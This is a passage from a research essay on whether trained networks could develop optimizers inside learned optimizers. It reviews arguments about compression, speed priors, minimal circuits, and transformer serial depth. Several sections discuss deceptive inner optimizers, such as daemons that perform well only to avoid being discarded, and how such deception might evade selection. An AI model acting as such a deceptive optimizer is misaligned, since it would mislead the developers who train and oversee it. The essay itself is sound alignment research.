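Hubinger and colleagues' other main argument is about compression. Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions with two exits each. Listing the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, and a bigger maze needs a longer list. A program that explores routes until it reaches the exit has the same length for every maze. If training favors short solutions strongly enough, it could therefore produce a general maze solver even from a single maze. The argument requires the task to have some structure, since a network trained to classify random noise would gain nothing from search.

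Pressure to compress favours a second learned optimizer less than the first, because a stored search is already short. If the network needs only one inner search, storing it will usually take less space than storing a procedure for finding it and a standard for recognizing it. If the network needs thousands of inner searches, a procedure that generates them could be shorter than the full collection, but a single search that takes its target as an input could be shorter still. The generating procedure is the shortest option only if the searches differ in method as well as in target.

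Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the premise that training favors short programs. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. If computation were unlimited, the shortest program for a task would usually be some kind of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which takes only a line or two to describe but is extremely slow because it sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order.

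Gradient descent works under a different constraint, because developers fix the size of the computation in advance and training finds the weights that make the best use of it. Vendrov imagines a computation limited to 50 sequential steps, each of about 100 million simple arithmetic operations, with 100 kilobytes of working memory. Within those limits, each candidate that a search evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better direct answer. He thinks that training under such limits could well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" rather than a search.

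Vendrov allows some exceptions. In randomized mazes, heuristics have few regularities to exploit, so search has little competition from them. Evolution did have to compress, because it selects a genome that specifies the brain only indirectly. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets every weight directly, a contrast Hubinger and colleagues also draw. Vendrov's argument covers only processes that compare many candidates, so gradient descent might still produce systems that pursue goals by control, as a thermostat does.

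The objection is stronger against a second level. A first-level search competes with heuristics for the network's computation, while a run-time optimizer competes with both the heuristics and the first-level search. The network also has to spend computation finding the run-time optimizer before benefiting from it.

### Does gradient descent prefer short solutions?

One way to test this is to start training from a short, exact solution and see whether training preserves it. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) did this with small recurrent networks that perfectly solved simple language tasks, such as matching brackets or predicting strings in which a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's. It compared four training objectives. Three are common: no penalty on the weights, a penalty on their absolute values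 (L1), and a penalty on their squares (L2). The fourth penalized the number of bits needed to write the network down.

In the first experiment, an evolutionary search altered both the weights and the structure of the networks. A network for a small fragment of English began at 870 bits. Under the L2 penalty, it grew to 1,330 bits and its test loss ended 21% above the best possible value. Under the description-length penalty, it shrank to 414 bits and its test loss ended 2% above the best possible value. The differences were much smaller when only the weights could change. Gradient descent also drifted away from the exact solutions under L1, L2 or no penalty in all three tasks where it could be used.

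Small weights are not necessarily simple. Abudy and colleagues point out that 0.1 is the short fraction 1/10, while the smaller number 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000. The L2 penalty is lower for the second. Gradient descent can't minimize description length directly, because the length changes in jumps and has no usable slope. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the penalties around one optimal network and shows that the L1 and L2 surfaces are smooth, while the description-length surface is highly irregular.

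These results support Vendrov, though the networks are tiny and the standard of success is unusually strict. The work by Wurgaft and colleagues is evidence against Vendrov, since a preference for compressible strategies explains their transformers well. Both findings can hold if the preference exists but enough training on a finite dataset can override it. Such a preference might be enough to favour one search in a varied environment, but it gives little reason to expect a second, which would save less space and use more computation.

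### One search with many targets

John Wentworth's reply, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He argues that efficient search does not work by listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. For example, a person planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, without ever comparing whole plans.

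Wentworth gives two reasons to expect training to produce this kind of search. The first is that general methods exist for generating heuristics. The best understood is relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the answer to guide the search for a solution to the original. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest route a straight line, so a search can first try the directions that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. The second reason is that heuristics like this depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so a network could reuse them for many goals.

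His other reason is that a search can be recursive. A search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for a route to Sacramento first, which is the same sort of problem with a different endpoint. If solving subproblems is useful, training would favour one search that accepts any target, because storing it takes less space than storing a separate search for each target.

Vendrov partly conceded in the comments on Wentworth's post. He accepted that heuristic generators are a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses heuristic distance estimates. He thought recursion was an even stronger reason, "but only in recurrent neural architectures". A recurrent network runs the same weights repeatedly, so it can reuse a stored routine. A transformer has separate weights in each layer, so a routine stored in the tenth layer can't run again in the twentieth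 unless training has also stored a copy there.

Vendrov still rejected the compression argument, because he thought ordinary training favors small weights rather than short programs. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, suggested that these may be nearly the same, because networks with fewer independent features tend to sit in broader low regions of the loss, which training finds more easily. Vendrov agreed that this would change his mind if it were true. The experiments by Abudy and colleagues are evidence against a close equivalence, but they don't settle the question because they measured the length of the weights rather than the number of features.

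Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an optimizer. Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition would cover Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method that solves a set of equations directly. It is not an optimizer in the 2019 sense, because it doesn't compare candidates.

Wentworth's argument for recursion counts against a second optimizer, because a search that accepts any target can be reused. The network runs the same procedure when it looks for Sacramento. The argument from heuristics comes closer to a second level, because relaxation creates a new criterion at run time. "Reduce the straight-line distance" can conflict with "reach the exit", for example when the most direct path leads to a dead end. In A*, however, the new criterion affects only the order in which the search explores. The algorithm adds the estimated remaining distance to the distance already covered, and it stops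 only when it reaches the exit.

A network with little computation to spare might skip those checks and simply follow a rule such as "step to the neighbouring square with the shortest straight-line distance to the exit". If the network's own search had selected that rule over others, the result would be a very weak second-level optimizer whose criterion differs from the mesa-objective. So although a tight computational budget generally counts against a second level, it also gives some reason to use a crude one without supervision.

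### Can training reach a second optimizer?

Gradient descent can miss the best available solution because it moves by small steps, each of which has to lower the loss or at least not raise it much. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm reachable if some path of roughly steady improvement leads to it. Optimizers may be hard to reach because a partial one can be useless. For example, a network that generates candidate plans but can't evaluate them performs no better than it would without them.

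How readily training produces even one search algorithm depends heavily on the data. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to choose the next step on a path through a graph of points joined by one-way links. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually a step or two away, and a model trained on 883 million such examples did poorly when the goal was farther away. The same architecture was almost perfect after training on graphs designed so that shortcuts would fail and long searches would be as common as short ones.

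The larger the graph, the harder it was to train a model to search, and adding parameters did not help. Letting the model write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult.

These models learned to search by keeping, for every point in the graph, a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer enlarges all these sets at once by merging them. The steps are spread across the layers, and the network has no separate routine it could call on a subproblem. A learned search doesn't have to be the reusable kind that Wentworth describes.

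Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that training can produce a different kind of search, depth-first search, which follows one branch until it gets stuck, then backs up and tries another. A two-layer transformer can learn to do this, writing down one point of the graph at a time, and then succeed on graphs that were not in its training data. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and carefully chosen data. The training examples are records of depth-first searches, so the network gets credit for each correct move and does not have to discover the whole procedure first.

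A second optimizer would need favorable conditions twice. Training first has to produce a search over policies or algorithms, and then that search has to start returning candidates that themselves run a search. Ordinary data will rarely demonstrate each move of the second step. By analogy with the results of Kim and colleagues, training would also have to make shortcuts fail, including the shortcut of storing an inner search instead of finding one.

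A second optimizer could still develop gradually. Suppose a network already selects among policies for an unfamiliar maze. Policies that look one square ahead may do a little better than fixed tables of moves, and policies that look two squares ahead may do a little better again. Each change would lower the loss slightly, so training would not have to preserve a partly built optimizer that brought no benefit. It is therefore harder for training to reach the first search over policies than to reach a second optimizer once that search exists.

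### When a search is already there

Developers sometimes write the search by hand, as they did with the tree search in Leela Chess Zero. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such designs reduce the pressure for a learned optimizer, because the hand-written search already provides much of the optimization that a learned one would.

A learned search should similarly reduce the pressure to learn another search below it. The better a network's first search solves each subproblem, the less a second can add. Built-in search also makes a second learned search less likely by making the first less likely.

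The kind of built-in search matters, though. A tree search returns moves, which can't be optimizers. If developers instead built in a procedure that fits a policy or model to each new input, they would supply the learner that a second level needs.

### Subroutines with ends of their own

A network might also develop an optimizer because it has to predict one. People plan, so a model trained to predict what people do may have to reproduce some of their planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this could require a process similar to human judgment, including motives for choosing one option over another.

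A network that predicts the next move of a person walking through a maze might run a small planner for each of several aims the person could have, such as reaching (10, 10) or getting as far as possible from the start. It would then predict the next move using the planner that best matched the moves so far. The outer search selects for accurate prediction, but the planner it selects has a different criterion. Here the training objective rewards the inner planner directly, even if the run contains few sub-instances. The arrangement still falls a little short of the strict case if training has stored the planner and the network chooses only the aim at run time.

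Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that subroutines like this are unlikely to take over the system that contains them. They discuss imitation learners, models trained to predict what a person would do, and answer six arguments that such models could cause human extinction. Several of those arguments involve a subroutine that pursues its own goals.

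Their simplest point is that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose a planning subroutine works out which emails and bank transfers would lead to the manufacture of some computers. Its output is a set of values in memory. Nothing happens unless another part of the system carries out the plan, and a model that uses the plan only to predict a person's behavior need not do so.

They also consider a subroutine that does choose actions, by directing the network's attention during a prediction. To do this well, it needs to model the effects of its choices. It only needs to model their effects on the current computation, because its task ends when the prediction is made. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world would be more complicated and would explain its past experience no better. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the subroutine would not act on the outside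 world, because it would not represent its actions as having effects there.

A third argument is that training would tend to degrade a subroutine that has its own long-term aims but behaves well during training. Such a subroutine's only contribution during training is to approve the output of another part of the network that does the imitating. A component that always answered "yes" would work equally well, so the subroutine's weights add nothing to accuracy, and gradient descent will tend to put them to other uses. Cohen and Hutter are more cautious about networks with recurrence or shared weights, where the same weights may serve both the subroutine and the imitation. They expect the subroutine to decay there too, much as a network trained on both images and sound would gradually lose its ability with sound if training continued on images alone.

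These arguments make it less likely that a second-level optimizer would have broad aims or control over what the system does, but they don't show that none will arise. The planner in the maze example could exist, have its own criterion and be useful, while having no aims beyond the current prediction. The arguments also apply only to imitation. Cohen and Hutter say that agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term pose a much greater risk, and developers now use reinforcement learning as well as imitation to train leading language models.

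The argument from training is also weaker for an optimizer that a network builds at run time. Such an optimizer has no weights of its own, so gradient descent can remove it only by changing the network that builds it. Training will do this only if the optimizer lowers performance or takes up capacity that the network could use better. If the optimizer improves predictions throughout training, training will preserve the process that builds it, even if the optimizer's criterion would give bad results in situations that training never covered.

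## Does selecting for fast programs rule out optimizers inside optimizers?

In theory, selecting for fast programs does not rule out optimizers inside optimizers. The selection acts on the total computation a program uses, and a program that learns at run time may spend most of its computation on learning rather than on running what it has learned. A very efficient search could therefore produce a wasteful optimizer that survives the selection. This argument assumes that learning at run time is the way to do the task with the least computation. Vendrov's claim that search makes poor use of limited computation challenges that assumption.

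### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", an optimizer with ends of its own. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, which combine bits by rules such as AND and OR. It contains no loops, and its size is the number of gates. To make "solves a problem" precise, take a distribution D over inputs and a score R(x, y), between −1 and 1, for giving the answer y to the input x. A circuit C solves the problem if its average score is at least zero:

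E[R(x, C(x))] ≥ 0, with x drawn from D.

Christiano worries that someone who picks an algorithm because it predicted well in the past might be picking a daemon that predicted well only because it had worked out that bad predictors get discarded. In new conditions, the daemon might instead choose predictions that advance its own goals.

Christiano was fairly sure that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A program's running time doesn't affect its weight, and he blamed the problem on "too much compute".

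Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that the shortest program that solves a hard enough task is probably an optimizer, because with unlimited computation a very short program can be a very powerful optimizer. Many such optimizers would benefit from being selected, so they have a reason to perform well during selection. But most of the simple objectives they could have differ from the one the developers intended.

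Suppose a 1,000-bit program solves a task by brute-force search in 10³⁰ steps, while a 1,200-bit program solves it directly in a million steps. Solomonoff induction gives the brute-force program 2²⁰⁰ times as much weight. Selection by circuit size would favor the direct program, because a circuit without loops needs separate gates for each step.

Christiano suspected that selecting only for efficiency would get rid of daemons. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well before it does so. If that takes 100 gates and the prediction takes 900, a circuit with the answer "yes" built in needs only 900. Selection would then favor this smaller circuit, which has no step where it could decide to predict badly. *Exorcizing the speed prior* (2018) offered a related argument, which its author called "very fake".

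The intuition is hard to prove because the two jobs may not use separate gates. The most natural proof would be a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. Christiano concluded that no efficient procedure of this kind exists, because a daemon could be cryptographically obfuscated so that its parts can't be efficiently separated. For every daemon, there might still be a smaller circuit that solves the problem, but a proof would have to show this without giving an efficient way to build one.

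### Merging many tasks into one

Hubinger's post argues that the smallest circuit can in fact be deceptive. He uses the word broadly, for a model that generalizes in a way that causes a malign failure. The argument treats each task T as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving between states, and a reward for each action. V_T(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect on task T. The proof then has five steps:

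1. Take a set of N tasks, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average value over the set is at least B. Assume that π_learn works by searching for a good policy for the task it faces and then running that policy.
2. Assume that on one of these tasks, T_bad, the policy that π_learn finds is deceptive.
3. Merge the tasks into a single process, T\*. Each run of T\* begins by drawing one of the N tasks at random, with equal probability, along with a starting state for it. The run then follows that task's rules and never crosses into another task.
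4. The value of a policy on T\* is its average value on the original tasks, V_T\*(π) = (1/N) Σ V_T(π). A circuit therefore reaches B on T\* exactly when it reaches an average of B on the set, so the smallest circuit for T\* is π_learn again.
5. Some runs of T\* begin in T_bad, where π_learn finds and runs a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for the single task T\* is therefore deceptive.

Hubinger's example of a suitable task is "classify this image according to this training data". One input might contain fifty labeled photographs of two bird species and one unlabeled photograph. Another might contain X-rays instead. A circuit could handle all such inputs by training a small classifier on the labeled images and running it on the unlabeled one. The gates never change, so the classifier exists only in the bits that pass through them, much as a run-time optimizer in a neural network exists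 only in the activations.

This has the structure of a second-level case. The selection of circuits is level 0, the learner π_learn is level 1, and the policy it finds is level 2. But an ordinary image classifier is not an optimizer, so the bird photographs alone would not produce a mesa-mesa-optimizer. T_bad would have to be a task for which π_learn finds a policy that itself searches, such as the look-ahead rule the maze learner might select.

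### Why a fast search can return a slow policy

Selecting the smallest circuit doesn't force the policy inside it to be efficient too. The running time of a program that learns a policy and then uses it is roughly

n(m + f + l) + f\*

where n is the number of candidate policies the search tries. For each candidate, m is the cost of generating it, f is the cost of running it on the practice data and l is the cost of scoring the result. The last term, f\*, is the cost of running the winner on the real problem.

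Suppose n = 1,000, m = 10, f = 100, l = 5 and f\* = 100. The total is 115,100 steps, and running the winner accounts for less than 0.1% of it. A winner that ran twice as fast would save 50 steps, but trying one more candidate to find it would take 115. The fastest program overall would therefore use the slower policy, which could spend some of its 100 steps pursuing its own objective.

Selecting for speed still puts some pressure on the policies. Halving f for every candidate would save 50,000 steps, so selection favors searches whose candidates are quick to test, which counts against very slow optimizers. But this pressure acts on the candidates in general and has little effect on the one that wins.

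In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger argues that a fast search will be biased towards the algorithms it can reach most easily, and that these are likely to be simple. This would reintroduce, one level down, the preference for simplicity that causes trouble in Solomonoff induction. The trouble should be milder there, because the policy has to run inside a circuit of limited size and can't use the vast computation that makes very short optimizers powerful. The steps from "easy to find" to "simple" and from "simple" to "deceptive" are plausible guesses that the proof doesn't establish.

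A commenter on Hubinger's 2019 post pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means, so it would work for any other property, such as "finds an optimizer and runs it". Suppose the smallest circuit for the whole set of tasks does this on at least one task. The same steps then produce a single task whose smallest circuit contains a second-level optimizer.

The commenter also noted that the proof doesn't need π_learn to search. The converse is trivial, since a single task is a set with one member. The merging step therefore shows only that a question about sets of tasks has the same answer as a question about single tasks, and any evidence that the answer is "yes" must come from the assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than he had presented it, but replied that the assumptions are believable because of the story about search.

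### Would the fastest program learn at all?

In another comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that the fastest program would learn a policy, since it could have the right policy written into it from the start. People use machine learning for image recognition because they don't know how to write the program directly, but a directly written program would be faster. Shah argued that if selection for speed removes deception as unnecessary computation, it should also remove the search and keep only the result. A program for several tasks could use "if" statements to identify the task and then run a stored policy.

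Hubinger replied that storing answers takes too many gates when there are enough tasks. His example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, which is shaped like a bowl. A table of answers needs more gates for each function it covers, while gradient descent needs the same number however many functions there are, so with enough functions gradient descent needs fewer gates than the table. He also pointed out that a minimal circuit is not the same as a fastest program. Looking up an entry in a huge table can be quick, but the table still takes up a huge number of gates.

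A rough calculation supports Hubinger's point about tables. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so a complete table needs about 2ⁿ entries. A procedure that takes t steps fits into a circuit of roughly t² gates. If n = 100 and the procedure takes n³ (a million) steps, it needs about 10¹² gates, compared with about 10³⁰ entries for the table. But a brute-force search that takes 2ⁿ steps has no advantage over the table. The smallest circuits could therefore contain efficient learning procedures but are unlikely to contain exhaustive searches.

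Shah accepted that a table would fail on an infinite family of inputs. He still expected the fastest program to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly, because general-purpose optimization is inefficient when the inputs have structure to exploit. Neither side can settle this by finding the smallest circuit, because computing its size is NP-hard for functions with several output bits, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

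The convex example is also weaker evidence for mesa-mesa-optimizers than for mesa-optimizers, because gradient descent on a convex function returns a list of numbers rather than an optimizer. Those numbers could be a model's parameters, but models with convex losses are usually too simple to run a search themselves, like the matrices that von Oswald and colleagues' transformers fit in context.

Tasks that involve many unfamiliar environments are better candidates for producing an optimizer inside an optimizer, because the easiest good policy to find might be one that looks ahead. But Shah's objection applies here too. If one kind of look-ahead works in all of them, the smallest circuit could have that planner built in rather than search for it.

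### Trained networks are not smallest circuits

Hubinger considers his counterexample quite natural, because it only requires an environment varied enough to involve some learning at run time. But the proof is about the smallest circuits, and gradient descent doesn't search for those. It adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size, so a forward pass normally takes about the same amount of computation whether or not the network uses it well.

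This weakens both sides of the argument. Christiano's intuition gives less protection, because training doesn't penalize unnecessary reasoning in a network with spare capacity. But a network with room to store many heuristics also has less need to learn at run time. The reduction shows that selection for efficiency can produce a harmful second level if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't estimate how often gradient descent would do so. Christiano didn't think the question about circuits mattered much for its own sake, because almost all realistic learning methods also strongly favor simplicity. He valued it as a clean problem for developing better concepts.

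Developers could add a preference for speed to training. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) discusses several ways to do this, including early exiting, which attaches output layers partway through a network and rewards the network for answering sooner. The paper distinguishes between limiting the most computation a program can use on any input and limiting the average. Suppose one input takes 100 steps to solve and another takes 10. A program that wastes 90 steps on the easy input still has a maximum of 100, so a limit on the maximum would not prevent the waste. But its average rises from 55 to 100, so a penalty on the average would discourage it.

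Colognese accepts that the fastest program could contain a search that favors deceptive models, but thinks this is unlikely, mainly because scheming uses computation without improving performance. This is a good argument about the program as a whole, but it is much weaker for a policy the program finds by searching. A penalty on average computation counts the whole search, and the policy's own running time may be a tiny part of the total.

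Memory weakens the argument at either level. Hubinger points out that a deceptive model could store its conclusion that it should pursue the training objective. Looking up the conclusion would take far less computation than deriving it again each time.

A strong preference for speed can also make a program worse at its task. Hubinger imagines training a program to predict the motion of balls in a box. If each ball hits only its close neighbors during training, the fastest program checks only for those collisions, and it fails once the balls mix. A more varied training set would help, but the risk of such failures still gives developers a reason to keep any preference for speed mild.

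### Passing a guarantee down a level

Even a training method that reliably produced safe models wouldn't guarantee the safety of what those models went on to learn. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger calls extending the guarantee to this further learning "forwarding" it. He gives the example of a model that has learned to choose whichever policy has the lowest expected loss. The developers might have strong assurance that the model isn't deceiving them and shares their objective, but they still wouldn't know whether the policy it chooses is safe, because a policy can do well on the available data for the wrong reasons. The model would face the same inner alignment problem in choosing a policy that the developers faced in training the model.

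Selecting for small circuits rewards the chosen circuit for being small, but not for searching for small circuits itself. Ideally, the criterion would be a fixed point, meaning that the search that scores best on it would use the same criterion to choose its own results. The guarantee would then hold at every level. Hubinger suggests that this problem may not be specific to speed, since the simplest search algorithm need not use the original standard of simplicity either.

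*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of work on this problem, describes two attempts at it by James Lucassen. One used a toy model of search called dovetailing, which runs one program for a step, then adds a second and runs both for a step, and so on. Such a search tends to find programs that are both short and fast, and changing how many programs it adds per round shifts the balance between shortness and speed. Lucassen looked for a balance that would reproduce itself at the next level but didn't find one, because small changes in the outer criterion could cause abrupt changes in the inner one.

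His other attempt restricted circuits to trees, in which each gate's output can go to only one place, so different tasks can't share gates. If the part that handles one task were larger than necessary, replacing it with a smaller one would shrink the whole circuit. A guarantee that the whole circuit is as small as possible therefore also covers its parts. But a tree can't reuse a result, so one needed in ten places takes ten copies of the same gates. According to the survey, such circuits are too limited for interesting problems.

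In 2021, Christiano wrote that he found Hubinger's counterexample reasonably convincing but did not think it was a reason to abandon penalties on computation. He asked whether the search for small circuits itself produces the deception, or whether a different search inside the chosen circuit does. If the search for small circuits is safe, developers could try to train the model to use the same kind of search in its own learning.

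He imagined a model that makes a long-range forecast, which its human evaluator can't check directly. The model trains a smaller predictor on past data by an unsafe method and reports that predictor's forecast, though it could have used a safe method instead. If the two methods gave different forecasts, an evaluator who understood why the safe method is better would trust its forecast more. Rewards based on the evaluator's judgment would therefore push the model towards safe learning, and the same reasoning could apply to any learning that the predictor did in turn.

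The proposal requires the safe method to be about as effective as the unsafe one, and Christiano said it was "totally unclear" whether a preference for speed could work recursively. The proposal also requires the evaluator to know how the model found its predictor. The evaluator may be able to learn this if the model writes out its procedure or runs a separate training program, but would have no such record if the predictor exists only in the activations of a forward pass.

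## Is there room for a second optimizer in a single forward pass?

A forward pass has room for a small optimizer, and even for a search that picks one from many candidates. It has much less room for building a complicated optimizer by repeated improvement, because each improvement depends on the previous one and the number of layers is fixed. The known methods for training one neural network inside another can use up a current language model's layers after a handful of training steps. But methods that need fewer layers may exist, and the newest models can solve hard problems without writing down any reasoning.

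### Width and depth

In Christiano's question about the smallest circuit, size means the number of gates. A circuit also has a depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven addition gates in any order. Adding them one after another gives a depth of seven, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, gives a depth of three. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would determine how long the computation took. Circuit depth therefore gives a precise definition of serial depth.

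A transformer is wide but shallow. It works on every input token at once, with thousands of activations for each, but information can only move up to the next layer or across to later tokens. A result that layer 40 computes for an early token can affect a later token only from layer 41 upwards. A longer prompt lets the network do more in parallel but hardly increases the number of steps it can do in sequence. A result can return to the bottom layer only through the text the model writes.

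Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put numbers on this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Each gate does one simple thing, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them, or applying a fixed function to one number. The circuit can't be vastly larger than the network, which rules out a giant lookup table. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of steps between points where a person could read the intermediate result. For a language model that reasons in text, this is the depth of one forward pass.

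Suppose each unit in a layer has four inputs. Multiplying the inputs by their weights takes one step, adding the four products in pairs takes two, and applying the unit's nonlinear function takes one, for a total of four. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. A transformer with L layers has to add across D activations and, in attention, across T tokens, so its depth is at most of order

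L(log T + log D).

This bound is proportional to the number of layers but barely changes with the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the bound for Google's Gemma 3 27B is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T steps, where T is the input length in tokens. That is 11,662 steps at the model's maximum input length of 2¹⁷ tokens, and only 20 fewer at half that length.

### Thousands of elementary steps, dozens of layers

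The figure of 11,662 is an upper limit on simple sequential arithmetic operations, not a count of reasoning steps. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of a circuit they knew would work, and a shallower one may exist. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has since made a tighter calculation for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that group covered. Redwood got 1,954 steps instead of 4,490, partly because it let a single gate carry out any operation on two 32-bit values.

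By Redwood's calculation, most of Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers have a depth of 73 steps. Ten of those steps compute the sum over 1,152 activations that produces each query, key and value. Matching a query with a key takes nine, and adding up the values takes another ten. The network can't use the 73 steps for 73 successive inferences, because the architecture fixes what each step does.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an extreme case. Each of its 61 layers runs a normalization procedure twice, taking about 100 steps each time, which adds about 12,200 steps to the calculated depth. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any reasoning. Redwood treats this as a flaw in the measure. The number of layers is a better guide to how many stages of a search could run one after another.

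Depth has also grown slowly. According to Redwood, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. In these models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the parameters used per token. If that pattern and the recent growth in training compute both continue, depth will increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Less is known about closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

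### What a shallow computation can't do

Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarize results in complexity theory showing that circuits of limited depth can compute anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant as the input gets longer or grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. So if a problem needs more depth than that, a transformer can't solve large instances of it without writing out intermediate steps.

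Planning is probably such a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on planning in Markov decision processes, the tasks with states, actions, chance outcomes and rewards that Hubinger used in his proof about circuits. An ordinary computer can find the best policy for such a task in a reasonable time, but if widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit of logarithmic depth and reasonable size can do so in general.

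The limit doesn't apply equally to every kind of planning. In a maze where moves always work, a network could find shortest routes by joining shorter ones. Let dₖ(a, b) be the length of the shortest route from a to b that uses at most 2ᵏ moves. Then

dₖ₊₁(a, b) = min over c of [dₖ(a, c) + dₖ(c, b)].

Each round doubles the length of the routes covered, so seven rounds cover 128 moves, enough for any maze of 100 squares. A round takes one step to add and seven to find the smallest of 100 sums, so solving the maze takes 7 × 8 = 56 elementary steps, although each round involves a million additions. Kim, He and colleagues found a search in their small transformers that works on a similar principle, merging sets of reachable points.

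If moves sometimes fail at random, this shortcut no longer works. The best move now depends on how good each possible next position is, which depends on the best move there, and so on. The standard method works backwards from the end, one move per round. With 1,024 states and four actions, a round takes about 14 elementary steps: one to multiply values by probabilities, ten to add them up, one to add the reward and two to pick the best action. Looking 100 moves ahead would take about 1,400 steps, far below the ceiling for Gemma 3 27B. But if each layer could complete only one round, a network with 61 layers could look ahead at most 61 moves.

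These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Any given network has a fixed depth and a maximum input length, so the theorems don't rule out its solving any particular small problem. They make a large, general-purpose planner in a single pass unlikely, and two nested planners even less likely, but a second-level optimizer could be small and specialized.

### The price of building an optimizer in one pass

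Hubinger's argument about fast programs added up all the computation in a search, so trying 1,000 candidates cost 1,000 times as much as trying one. Depth works differently because a wide network can test many candidates at once. What costs depth is improving the candidates in successive rounds. If a search takes r rounds, running a candidate takes f layers and scoring it takes l layers, then finding the winner and running it on the real problem takes about

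r(f + l) + f

layers. With f = 10 and l = 2, four rounds take 58 layers, which nearly fills a 61-layer network before it has read the input or produced an answer. A single round takes only 22.

Gradient descent searches over many rounds, and researchers have worked out in detail what resources it would need to run inside a forward pass. In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023) designed a network of fewer than 2 billion parameters that can fine-tune a 125-million-parameter transformer within one pass. The large network runs the small one on part of the input, calculates and applies updates to the small one's weights, and then uses the updated model to predict the rest. Since the large network's weights can't change at run time, the design stores the small model's weights in the activations, initially at extra positions placed before the text.

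Panigrahi and colleagues estimate that earlier designs would have needed trillions of parameters for a much simpler inner model, and they write that this size had made the safety concern about hidden inner training seem minor. Their design uses fewer parameters because it approximates the gradient and updates only some of the inner model's weights. The approximation works fairly well. In a test on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, with the first 30% of each sequence used for training, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the small model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 25.6 to 24.9, and the simulated version lowered it to 25.1.

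This shows that an inner model can be much larger than the matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments. It is weaker evidence about a second optimizer, because the inner transformer had already been trained in the ordinary way and the forward pass only adjusted it. Any optimizer inside it would mostly have come from that earlier training. Each extra adjustment also makes the large network deeper, and the researchers tried no more than three. They designed the network by hand, with changes to the standard architecture, and they say it offers limited insight into existing models.

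Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, give an explicit formula for the number of layers. Simulating L steps of gradient descent on an inner network with N layers takes

(2N + 4)L

layers. In each step, N layers run the inner network forwards and another N carry the error backwards through it. The other four calculate two sets of derivatives, make the change to the weights and keep the new weights within a fixed range. The forward and backward stages have to happen in order because each layer of the inner network depends on its neighbor.

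| Inner network | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| 4 layers | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| 10 layers | 24 | 48 | 120 |

Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, could fit two training steps on a four-layer inner network or one on a ten-layer network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 61, could fit five steps on the four-layer network, with one layer left over. Running the trained network on a new input by the same method takes as many layers as that network has, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be three layers short. Five steps on a ten-layer network, followed by a run, would take 130 layers. If layer counts grew at the 22% a year that Redwood projects for depth, going from 61 layers to 130 would take nearly four years.

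The outer network would also have to spend all of its layers on this one job, and five steps are very few. The small transformers that Kim, He and colleagues trained to search a graph needed hundreds of millions of examples, while the construction by Wu and colleagues starts with every inner weight at zero. A few steps might fit a useful curve to the data in the prompt, but they are very unlikely to turn an untrained network into a second-level optimizer, which would have to generate candidates, compare them by a criterion and pick the best.

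### Cheaper designs

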